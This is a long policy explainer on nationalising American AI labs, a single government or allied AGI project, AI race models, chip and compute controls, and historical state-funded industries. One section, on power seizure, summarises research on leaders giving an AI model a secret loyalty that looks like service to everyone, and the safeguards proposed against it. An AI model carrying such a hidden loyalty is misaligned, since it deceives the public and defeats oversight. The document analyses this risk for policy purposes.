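| Anthropic, lower estimate | $1.3 trillion | $1.69 trillion | $76 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic, higher estimate | $1.75 trillion | $2.28 trillion | $102 billion | 11% |
| The same lab after a 90% fall from the lower estimate | $130 billion | $169 billion | $8 billion | 1% |

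At the lower estimate, the purchase price is almost twice the yearly defence budget, and each extra percentage point of interest adds about $17 billion a year to the cost. The lab's profits would not cover the interest for some time. Anthropic generated about $3.5 billion of cash after capital spending in the first half of 2026, a rate of $7 billion a year. The government would acquire the lab's savings, reducing the net price by perhaps a tenth, but would also take on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

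A government that paid market value for a lab could also overpay. Investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars because they expect its profits to rise enormously, but it would not earn those profits if nationalisation drove away its customers and researchers.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might be able to take control of the company for much less than its market value. A compulsory purchase would normally cost the market price without a premium, although shareholders could go to court for more. Congress could in theory pay less by taking only the founders' special share and the trust's shares, which carry control but no profits, and leaving ordinary investors with theirs. The founders would argue that control of a trillion-dollar company is worth a great deal even without the profits, and a court would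 have no obvious market price to use. Other shareholders might also sue if the value of their shares collapsed.

### Buying a lab after it fails

The August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, proposes that the government wait until investors give up on the labs, then split each lab in two. A public research organisation, similar to a national laboratory, would develop the models, while local or regional utilities would run the computers and charge regulated prices.

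Waiting for the lab's value to fall would reduce the price by far more than any legal manoeuvre. After a 90% fall, the yearly interest on the purchase would be about $8 billion, less than a twentieth of the roughly $200 billion that the essay says Congress spends on research and development. If the lab was bankrupt, the government could also buy its assets without most of its debts, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. Anthropic's suppliers would then bear much of the loss on the $441 billion of computing that it has agreed to buy and cannot cancel. The cloud companies would lobby hard for the government to honour those contracts, which could make the rescue expensive.

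The value of a failed lab would depend on why it failed. If its models had fallen behind its competitors', the government would be buying inferior technology, and good researchers would have plenty of other offers. If investors had abandoned the whole industry, the lab might still have excellent models and staff with few alternatives. Buying a failed lab would therefore work much better in an industry-wide crash, when computing would also be cheap.

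Pay is a weak point in the proposal. Researchers' pay would match the civil service, and anyone dissatisfied could leave. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn many times that. One way round this may be to have a contractor run the lab, as with the national laboratories in the essay's comparison, because the contractor's employees would not be on federal pay scales. A contractor could pay more, but probably not the tens of millions of dollars that a surviving private lab might offer.

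Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the state to take over AI companies without paying their owners. He set out a plan in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars in November 2025, just after OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a government guarantee for the company's financing. If the companies asked for a rescue, the government could put them into receivership, which means handing control to an outside manager, and pay them barely enough to operate. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, repeats that the owners should get nothing and names the Defense Production Act as the means of taking the companies. But the Act contains no power of seizure, as he acknowledged in the earlier article, and the Constitution requires compensation. His stronger argument is that a company cannot easily refuse government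 control if it needs public money to survive.

The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government is already rescuing the industry through tax credits, direct investment and help with foreign sales. Readers of Schneier's site objected that private buyers would acquire anything worth saving, so taxpayers need not be involved. That is plausible for the customers and the software, but the most likely private buyers would be the big technology companies, so letting a lab fail could leave fewer organisations in control of frontier AI than nationalising it would.

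Anthropic does not look close to such a failure. It made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, excluding employees' share awards and some other accounting charges. But its finances could deteriorate quickly if sales did not cover the computing it has promised to pay for.

### Where would customers and researchers go?

Other American labs would probably gain most from a takeover of one lab. Business customers could switch to OpenAI or Google without moving their data abroad or running models themselves. But those labs would need enough spare computing capacity to serve them, and the nationalised lab would still hold contracts for a large amount of computing capacity. Prices could rise for everyone until the government released some of that capacity or suppliers took it back.

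Foreign customers, who already had a warning in the June restriction, might switch to open-weight models. Many of the best are Chinese, so a takeover meant to protect the American lead could give Chinese developers more users.

Researchers who left would mostly strengthen existing competitors, since few could raise enough money for the computing power a new frontier lab needs. Others could be forced out. Many staff at frontier labs are on work visas or have a second nationality, and jhallard points out that security clearance requirements could exclude them. The government could also steer talent by processing visas faster for labs it favours.

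Taking over one lab could change how the others behave. If officials gave chips and contracts to a cooperative lab that was behind, its competitors might struggle to match that support, while the favoured lab would face less pressure to improve. Alternatively, several labs might compete to please the government. Officials can check whether a lab follows their rules more easily than they can judge whether its research is going well, so they might reward obedience over good models. Strong commercial demand would limit this, because businesses would still pay for the best model.

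Investors might also lose confidence in every lab once a government had nationalised one. They remained calm in 2026, but had seen only a threat and a partial government boycott. A government could stop customers and staff from moving to domestic competitors by taking over those competitors too, which is one argument for a single national project.

### The case for public ownership

Schneier and his co-author think public labs could be more open than private ones and wouldn't need to sell advertising or train on unlicensed data. They also want to stop several companies from each spending enormous sums to train similar models. One public lab might use less energy and fewer chips, but duplicated work also lets labs test different methods when nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

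A more basic argument is that the public has already contributed to these models. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies built AI from humanity's collective work and that everyone should therefore own it. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half-ownership and says technology executives who predict mass job losses are in no position to call partial nationalisation unfair. Both arguments better support giving the public a share of the profits than putting the government in charge of the labs.

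Ackerman is more concerned with power, and objects to a few billionaires controlling a technology they compare to the atomic bomb. Sam Altman has said it might be better if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Some on the left reject nationalisation because they think a change of owner would not change what AI is for. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies design AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power. A public lab could choose different goals, but a government that needed the lab's income to recover the purchase price would be under pressure to sell the same labour-saving products.

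### The case against it

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposing case that competition reveals which ideas work, while officials would have to choose in advance which companies and methods to support. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that a government would have picked them. A supporter of public ownership could reply that the cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out. Nationalising one lab would also leave the others competing, so Thierer's objection is much stronger against a state monopoly.

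Thierer also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing politicians. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares until reformers concluded in the late 1970s that it protected the airlines from competition and should be abolished. But the airlines were private companies, so the example shows the danger of regulators who control prices and entry, whoever owns the firms. It would be an equally strong argument against some forms of AI licensing. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

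Thierer's argument about speech is harder to answer. People increasingly use AI models to find information and write, so a government that owned a lab could influence what millions of people read. Thierer notes that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Similar pressure on an AI lab might change how its models answer political questions, which users would find much harder to detect than a plant staying open. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that private labs can face such pressure too, but private ownership allowed the company to refuse in public and take the government to court. A public lab could have an independent board and publish the instructions it gives its models, but those protections would last only as long as Congress and the president respected them.

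The economist Tyler Cowen opposes nationalisation for a more practical reason, according to TBPN Digest (2026). He doubts that the government has the organisational ability to do the work, and notes that private companies build the strongest models even in China, where the state controls much more of the economy. Schneier and his co-author point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These labs have produced working models, but none has come close to the frontier, so they are not yet evidence that a state can run a leading lab.

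## What would change if one government project replaced the competing labs?

A single government project would end the race between American labs and give one organisation control of the country's strongest models. Proposals differ mainly in how many governments would share that control.

### Three designs

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. It proposed long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies but did not settle who would own the models. If the government copied its wartime atomic contracts, it would own the models' weights, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably use them first. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, leaves the labs separate,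 so it is not such a project.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He bases it most closely on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more of the technology. The United States would make the decisions, and allies or companies that disagreed could leave. The partnership would train its models in American data centres guarded by US security agencies. Allies could use the models online. Alternatively, licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the weights and adapt them.

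*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a more international plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all supply the chip industry. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the main idea as giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions while leaving daily management to the United States. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Choosing a lab, deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

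| | US national project | Allied partnership | Intelsat-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights | Probably the US government | Unsettled, but licensed bodies could hold copies | The body itself |
| Who may use the models | US agencies first, others if Washington agrees | Allies and licensed companies | Members, and non-members that follow the rules |
| What happens to firms outside | They could lose access to new chips | They get older chips and can build smaller models | They need permission for very large training runs |

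Under the Intelsat-style plan, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, so no single country could take a model. This protects stored copies, but a data centre has to assemble the weights to run the model, so the plan also gives every founder a switch that can shut the data centres down. Forethought accepts that the US government might refuse this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

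Member countries would ban outside training runs above 10^27 FLOP, nearly 50 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, unless the body approved them. Non-members that accepted the same limit and did not attack members would get a share of the profits and paid access to some models. Members would cut all other countries out of AI trade.

Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety. He ranks the national project first for security and the private one first for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. In 2024 he expected that a company would have to risk its survival to build a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Amazon alone is now spending on that scale in a single year, which weakens that supporting argument and gives governments less reason to share the cost, though they may still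 want to share control.

### Ending rival training by controlling chips

A government could stop other labs from training frontier models by limiting their access to the newest chips, without banning the work or buying any companies. In Belfield's plan, chip companies would sell their newest accelerators to the partnership first, and eventually only to the partnership, which would pass them on to other users when the next generation arrived. A private lab could still train any model, but it would always have older hardware than the state project. It could join the project, adapt the project's models or build smaller ones of its own.

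Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government might effectively ban other labs from frontier training by using the Defense Production Act to reserve enough computing power for its own project. She accepts that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes such control practical. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses the same fact to argue that governments could enforce a legal cap on computing. But an order to Nvidia alone would leave Google and Amazon with chips of their own design. Much of the manufacturing is also in Taiwan, where American priority orders have no legal force, so Washington would need the cooperation of the chip designers and the Taiwanese government.

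Controlling only new chips would also work slowly. The five leading American labs already used about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would keep running. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, a lab with two-year-old chips pays about 70% more for the same training run. A rich lab could afford that, but it would suffer more from being unable to expand while the state project grew. To stop training at rival labs within months, the government would have to take over existing cloud capacity, which would also disrupt service to the labs' customers.

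### How large could one project be?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses two methods to estimate that a US project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, and the Apollo moon programme cost about 0.8%. The same shares of 2025 output would be $122 billion and $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that a government project spends the larger amount each year for three years, that 80% goes on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed for 100 days, they could complete a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

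Their other method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes one project gets most of the chips. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average demand. Berg and Ho think gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. They also suggest requisitioning power under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows this, but priority orders for turbines and other equipment would still help.

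The estimate assumes ample money and political support. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted the project. Developers also need time for smaller experiments before a huge training run, and more money does not shorten all of them. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit set by chips and power than to a forecast.

Private spending has since passed the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagined. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about three times as much, $730 billion, on capital projects in 2026, although much of that computing will serve customers. A government that only added $244 billion a year would be one large buyer among several. A single project would gain mainly by pooling existing machines. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs together used 3.5 times as much compute as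 OpenAI, the largest of them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Using all the pooled machines for training would leave none for the labs' customers.

### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead AI developers to take risks. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

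Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know it. The stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. This lowers its score to 0.6, but the weaker team could match that only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If hostility falls to 0.5, the weaker team benefits somewhat from its rival's success, so it has more to lose by taking that risk. The stronger team can then raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the risk to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

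If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level. With n teams, the risk is:

Risk = 1 − µ / (e × n)

The risk is zero if µ is at least e × n. A team that cuts safety has a better chance of winning, but it also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more competitors, so the team loses less by cutting safety. The table uses the model's formulas with a maximum capability of µ = 1.

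| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk throughout the table. The risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut back on safety. Frontier labs publish test results and watch each other's releases, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column.

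Adding teams can instead lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10, full hostility and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If a disaster mainly ruined the team responsible, teams would be more careful, because losing the race would be less bad than causing the disaster. Another assumption is that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a delay. In the model, a single project with no competitors would therefore choose complete safety and face no risk. A real project might take every known precaution and still cause a disaster, because nobody yet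 knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe.

A US project would still have a foreign competitor, and merging the American labs could make the remaining race more hostile. If five American labs and one Chinese lab have a hostility of 0.3 and nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 44%. If the American labs merge and the two national projects are fully hostile, the risk rises to 50%, even though there are now two teams instead of six. These hostility figures are invented, but they show that a merger helps only if it does not make relations with China much worse.

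### Would a merger slow the American labs?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a newer model to study the speed of development between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that moves faster is more likely to win customers but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all labs share. If it slows down, its competitors get most of the safety benefit without slowing down themselves.

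In Gan's main scenario, three labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. A binding limit on the share of computing each lab spends on making its models more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. In the model, a merged project would choose the same slow pace, since it would have no competitor to beat and would bear the whole risk itself. The government could therefore get the same benefit by regulating three separate labs.

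If just one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the risk falls only to 57%. The companies behind the five leading American labs, along with Nvidia, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8%. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, and the United States could hardly take 69 months if China were half a year behind. If the rule can delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the risk in the main scenario falls from 75% to only 47%.

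Competition can also encourage safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that competing labs have reasons to expose faults in each other's models and publish safety research. Customers may also prefer safer products if they can tell which are safer. A merger would remove these incentives, and teams inside the project might still compete for computing power and promotion.

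### How might China respond?

Supporters of a single project hope that it would increase the American lead and leave time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. If Berg and Ho are right, pooling compute could add about a year to a lead of roughly half a year, as long as everything else stays the same. Forethought doubts that everything else would stay the same. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to delay the American project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project. Pausing a project that Congress had funded to beat China might also be politically impossible, however large its lead.

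In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon. It could use cyberattacks to ruin training runs or, in an extreme case, physically attack the data centres. They expect rival states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening such sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

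Barnett and Scher argue that this form of deterrence works only if each country can see what the other is building and disrupt it. Security therefore has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government in. A national project would aim to keep out rival governments too, so if it succeeded, China might have to guess how close the project was to a breakthrough. China could also threaten private labs if it thought they were close to one, so keeping the labs separate would not remove the danger of sabotage.

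Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a national one. An American president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if several governments knew when each training run began. The partners could also share some safety-test results with Beijing without revealing how the models work. China might not find this reassuring, because the same plan would keep it from buying the best chips.

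Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage over the others, and that racing makes nuclear conflict and unsafe AI more likely. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. But under a cooperative agreement, each side would need a way to check that the other was not training a prohibited model. A joint project among allies might at least develop the inspection methods.

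### Protecting the weights

One project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could use the best government security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a strong version of this security case, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. There is little public evidence of stolen weights, but successful espionage rarely leaves evidence.

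A single government project would be a more valuable target, and China would probably try harder and sooner to break in. A very large project might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate labs did, giving spies more ways in. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China.

Strong security burdens a lab whoever owns it. Belfield describes what protection against a hostile state could involve: windowless rooms, no personal phones or ordinary office software, intrusive checks on employees' private lives, and limits on foreign staff and travel. He expects this to slow research and make hiring harder. No company would adopt these measures alone, because it would fall behind its competitors, so the government would have to impose the same rules on all of them and help them comply. If it can do that for three or four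 labs, security alone does not justify merging them.

### Could a small group use the project to seize power?

Competing labs limit each other's power. They have to sell good models to keep their customers, and their experts can expose a rival's misconduct. A single project would have no commercial reason to offer the public its best model. It would also work more closely with the president and the security agencies than several labs could, so fewer independent people would be able to object.

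Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a single government project could lead to dictatorship. Today, soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of their work. Leaders could openly build systems that obey only them, or give a secret loyalty to a model that appears to serve everyone. They could also keep the most powerful models for themselves. A single project would make secret loyalties harder to discover, because few outsiders would have the skill and access to examine its models.

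Proposed safeguards are meant to replace the checks that competition provides. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a formal channel, and either staff or leadership could order an emergency pause. A team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

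Forethought's essay suggests limiting the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project could then give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and use to compete for customers. This would preserve competition in products but not in frontier training, and the project could still keep its strongest model to itself.

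The main objection is that leaders can cancel a safeguard more easily than they can remove a competitor. A board that depends on Congress may not restrain a president who controls both the army and the best AI. The Intelsat-style plan offers stronger protection, because other countries would hold switches and parts of the weights. But the United States would house half of the computing hardware, and in a crisis it might be able to seize it and ignore the treaty.

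Keeping the labs separate doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. Belfield points out that only four or five companies could work at the frontier in 2024, so a merger would further concentrate an already concentrated field. If one private lab's AI began to improve itself quickly, that lab could leave the others behind and become a single project without any government decision. Forethought suggests making the leading lab sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which also counts gains from better algorithms) used for its best model. This would limit its lead, but it would also give thieves more copies to target.

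Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain, and thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. A merger is also harder to undo than a rule. Congress can relax a training limit that proves too strict, but it cannot easily rebuild four competing labs once their staff, chips and customers have gone.

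## What happened when governments funded strategic industries instead of seizing them?

Public money has sometimes created lasting competitors, such as the aircraft maker Airbus and the chipmaker TSMC. In other cases it mainly helped existing firms, or paid for new factories that soon stood idle. The outcome depended heavily on who could get the money, what they had to do in return and whether they could sell to customers other than their own government. Six programmes show these differences. The American supercomputer centres of the 1980s, and the network that linked them, are the closest precedent for public compute.

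### What would have happened without the money?

Nobody can observe how a subsidised industry would have developed without the subsidy. American chipmakers, for example, regained world market share after the government began to fund their research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. But the dollar also fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand moved towards the microprocessors that American firms made well. Comparing the industry before and after 1987 would mix the effects of these changes with the subsidy's. Governments also choose whom to fund, so comparing subsidised firms with others raises the same selection problem as comparing state-owned companies with private ones.

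One remedy is to compare funded firms or places with similar unfunded ones, after checking that both groups were following the same trend before the funding began. The comparison can still mislead if the subsidy affects the unfunded group. For example, when a subsidised firm takes customers from an unsubsidised one, the gap between them overstates the gain to the industry.

Economists can instead model the whole industry. They estimate each firm's costs from its past behaviour, then simulate what the firms would have done without the subsidy. This captures the subsidy's effect on competitors, but the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. A single company such as Airbus rarely has a good comparison group, so the evidence is weaker.

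### Wartime research contracts

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to invent things the armed forces needed. It spent over $9 billion in 2022 prices on more than 2,200 contracts, which contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and early work on the atomic bomb. Many contracts let the recipients keep their patents.

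Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the patents that came out of these contracts. They divided American invention into clusters, each a single field of technology in a single county, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated this relationship for the years 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

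The cluster effect accounts for places that always patented more, and the year effect accounts for national ups and downs. β, which can differ each year, measures how far heavily funded clusters had moved ahead of lightly funded ones. It was close to zero before 1940, so the two groups had been growing at about the same rate. After the war, the heavily funded clusters moved ahead, and those with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to their pre-war levels.

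Gross and Sampat found similar growth in clusters that received little government research money after the war, so continued Cold War funding does not explain the growth. The wartime contractors and patents that cited wartime inventions did not account for it either. Much of it came from companies that moved research into the area and companies that had never patented before. Patenting within the funded clusters became less concentrated, mainly because the largest patent owner's share fell. More new electronics manufacturers also appeared in the counties where OSRD had funded related research.

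Some of this growth may have moved from elsewhere in the United States. To test for a national effect, the two economists compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting rose over 50% more after the war in the United States than in the other two countries. That suggests a national gain, although Britain and France were recovering from much greater war damage.

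OSRD chose whoever could deliver good results fastest rather than trying to spread its money widely, and much of the funding went to elite universities and laboratories. Competition still grew because people and knowledge spread beyond the original contractors. The same process widened the gap between funded places and the rest of the country.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing methods after losing market share to Japan. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year for eight years, roughly half the budget. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million of sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. SEMATECH also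 refused to admit the American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) distinguishes two possible effects of the subsidised consortium SEMATECH on its members' total research spending. Spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed members to useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others. It should have fallen if SEMATECH let them share research they would all have done anyway, because with 14 members, one dollar spent on a shared project could replace 14 dollars of identical work.

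Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's founders. After allowing for each company's usual level of spending, its age and industry-wide changes, they found that membership reduced research spending by an amount equal to 1% to 1.8% of sales. In 1991 the reduction came to about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending. They therefore favour the explanation that members spent less because they shared research instead of duplicating it, which would mean the consortium was useful but companies had enough reason to pay for it themselves. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members became better at making chips.

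In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang doubt that a fall in research spending can settle the matter. Shared research may make a company's own projects more profitable, so it need not replace them. Savings from sharing could also attract new chipmakers, whose research would partly offset the cuts by existing ones. Even companies that share all their research may do less of it than society would want, because their customers keep some of the benefits.

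SEMATECH's members carried on without federal money from 1996 and paid more than they had before, so the consortium was clearly worth something to them. But this also suggests that they could have paid for it themselves earlier. By 1999 SEMATECH had become an international body with foreign members. It had helped an established industry cooperate, but there is little sign that it brought in new American chipmakers.

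### Backing one company: Airbus, ICL and TSMC

France and Germany set up Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. Its members were existing aircraft manufacturers, so it started with experienced engineers and factories. Governments paid much of the cost of developing each new model through launch aid, a loan that Airbus repaid from sales, so they lost money if the aircraft sold badly. In a long dispute at the World Trade Organization, the US government put the total subsidised financing at $18 billion. The WTO also found that Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

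Airbus needed patient owners, because in the mid-1970s it went well over a year with almost no orders for its first aircraft, the A300, and it did not overtake Boeing in yearly deliveries until 2003. By then Lockheed had stopped making airliners and Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas. Without Airbus, Boeing might have been left with almost no competition in large airliners. But by supporting Airbus, the subsidies may also have hastened the departure of the weaker American companies.

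In 2004, the economists Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated airlines' demand for large aircraft and found that prices rose by about 3.7% after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited government support for manufacturers. They would expect a rise of that size if the agreement had raised manufacturers' costs by 5%. Airlines around the world had therefore received part of the benefit of the subsidies through lower prices.

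Britain tried to create a similar challenger to IBM, the American company that dominated computing. In 1968 the government encouraged the main British makers of large computers to merge into International Computers Limited (ICL). It paid £3.5 million for about a tenth of the shares and gave £13.5 million for research. In the early 1970s it added £40 million of repayable support for a new range of machines. Government departments also bought most of their large computers from ICL without asking competitors to bid.

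Even after the merger, ICL never came close to IBM's scale. In 1981 ICL needed a British government guarantee for £200 million of loans. It increasingly relied on technology from the Japanese company Fujitsu, which bought 80% of ICL in 1990. The policy may not have caused ICL's failure, since IBM also defeated many competitors that had no state support. But guaranteed government orders gave ICL less reason to build machines that foreign customers would choose.

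Taiwan's government helped to found Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987 and took about 48% of the shares. The Dutch company Philips paid $58 million and contributed technology for 27.5%, which implies that the state's share cost about $100 million. Officials had to press Taiwanese businessmen to buy the remaining shares. The company also received engineers and equipment from a public research institute that had spent a decade learning to make chips.

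TSMC, which was created with public money, manufactured other companies' chip designs and sold none of its own. This made it cheaper for many later firms, such as Nvidia, to enter the industry, because they no longer needed their own factories. TSMC's customers were mostly foreign and could go elsewhere, so it had to match the best manufacturers. Chip manufacturing itself later became highly concentrated, with TSMC as the leader.

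Anyone who studied only TSMC and Airbus would overestimate the odds that a state-backed company succeeds, since both are famous partly because they succeeded. Taiwan also backed Vanguard International, a memory-chip maker that struggled and eventually turned to manufacturing chips for other companies.

### Chinese shipbuilding

China's support for its shipyards was much larger and affected hundreds of firms, so economists can study it more rigorously. In 2006 the government named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Yards received cheap coastal land, quick licences, subsidised steel, export credit and low-interest loans. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the government stopped approving new yards. From 2013 it directed support towards firms on a "White List".

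The government did not publish what it had spent, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred the subsidies from data on individual shipyards' output, investment and equipment from 1998 to 2014. If a yard built more ships after 2006 than its size and the prices of steel and ships could explain, they inferred that its costs had fallen and treated the unexplained fall as a subsidy. They estimated support for investment and entry in a similar way, then simulated the industry with and without each kind of subsidy.

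Under this method, any other improvement in Chinese yards after 2006 could look like a subsidy. The economists checked for this by comparing Chinese yards with those in Japan and South Korea and excluding the newest yards, which might have had better technology. The results were similar. They also had to assume that companies expected the policy to be permanent, which may not have been true.

One estimate puts the total cost of the government's support for shipbuilding at $91 billion from 2006 to 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue in those years. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), an earlier study by Kalouptsidi put the cost at about $4 billion, but it covered only one size of cargo ship.

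In the model, the subsidies more than doubled the number of new Chinese shipyards, from 64 without them to 143 with them. Market concentration also fell sharply. China's score on the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013.

About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that foreign yards would have built. South Korea's share of the world market fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Lower ship prices saved shipowners around the world about $42 billion, but few of those owners were Chinese.

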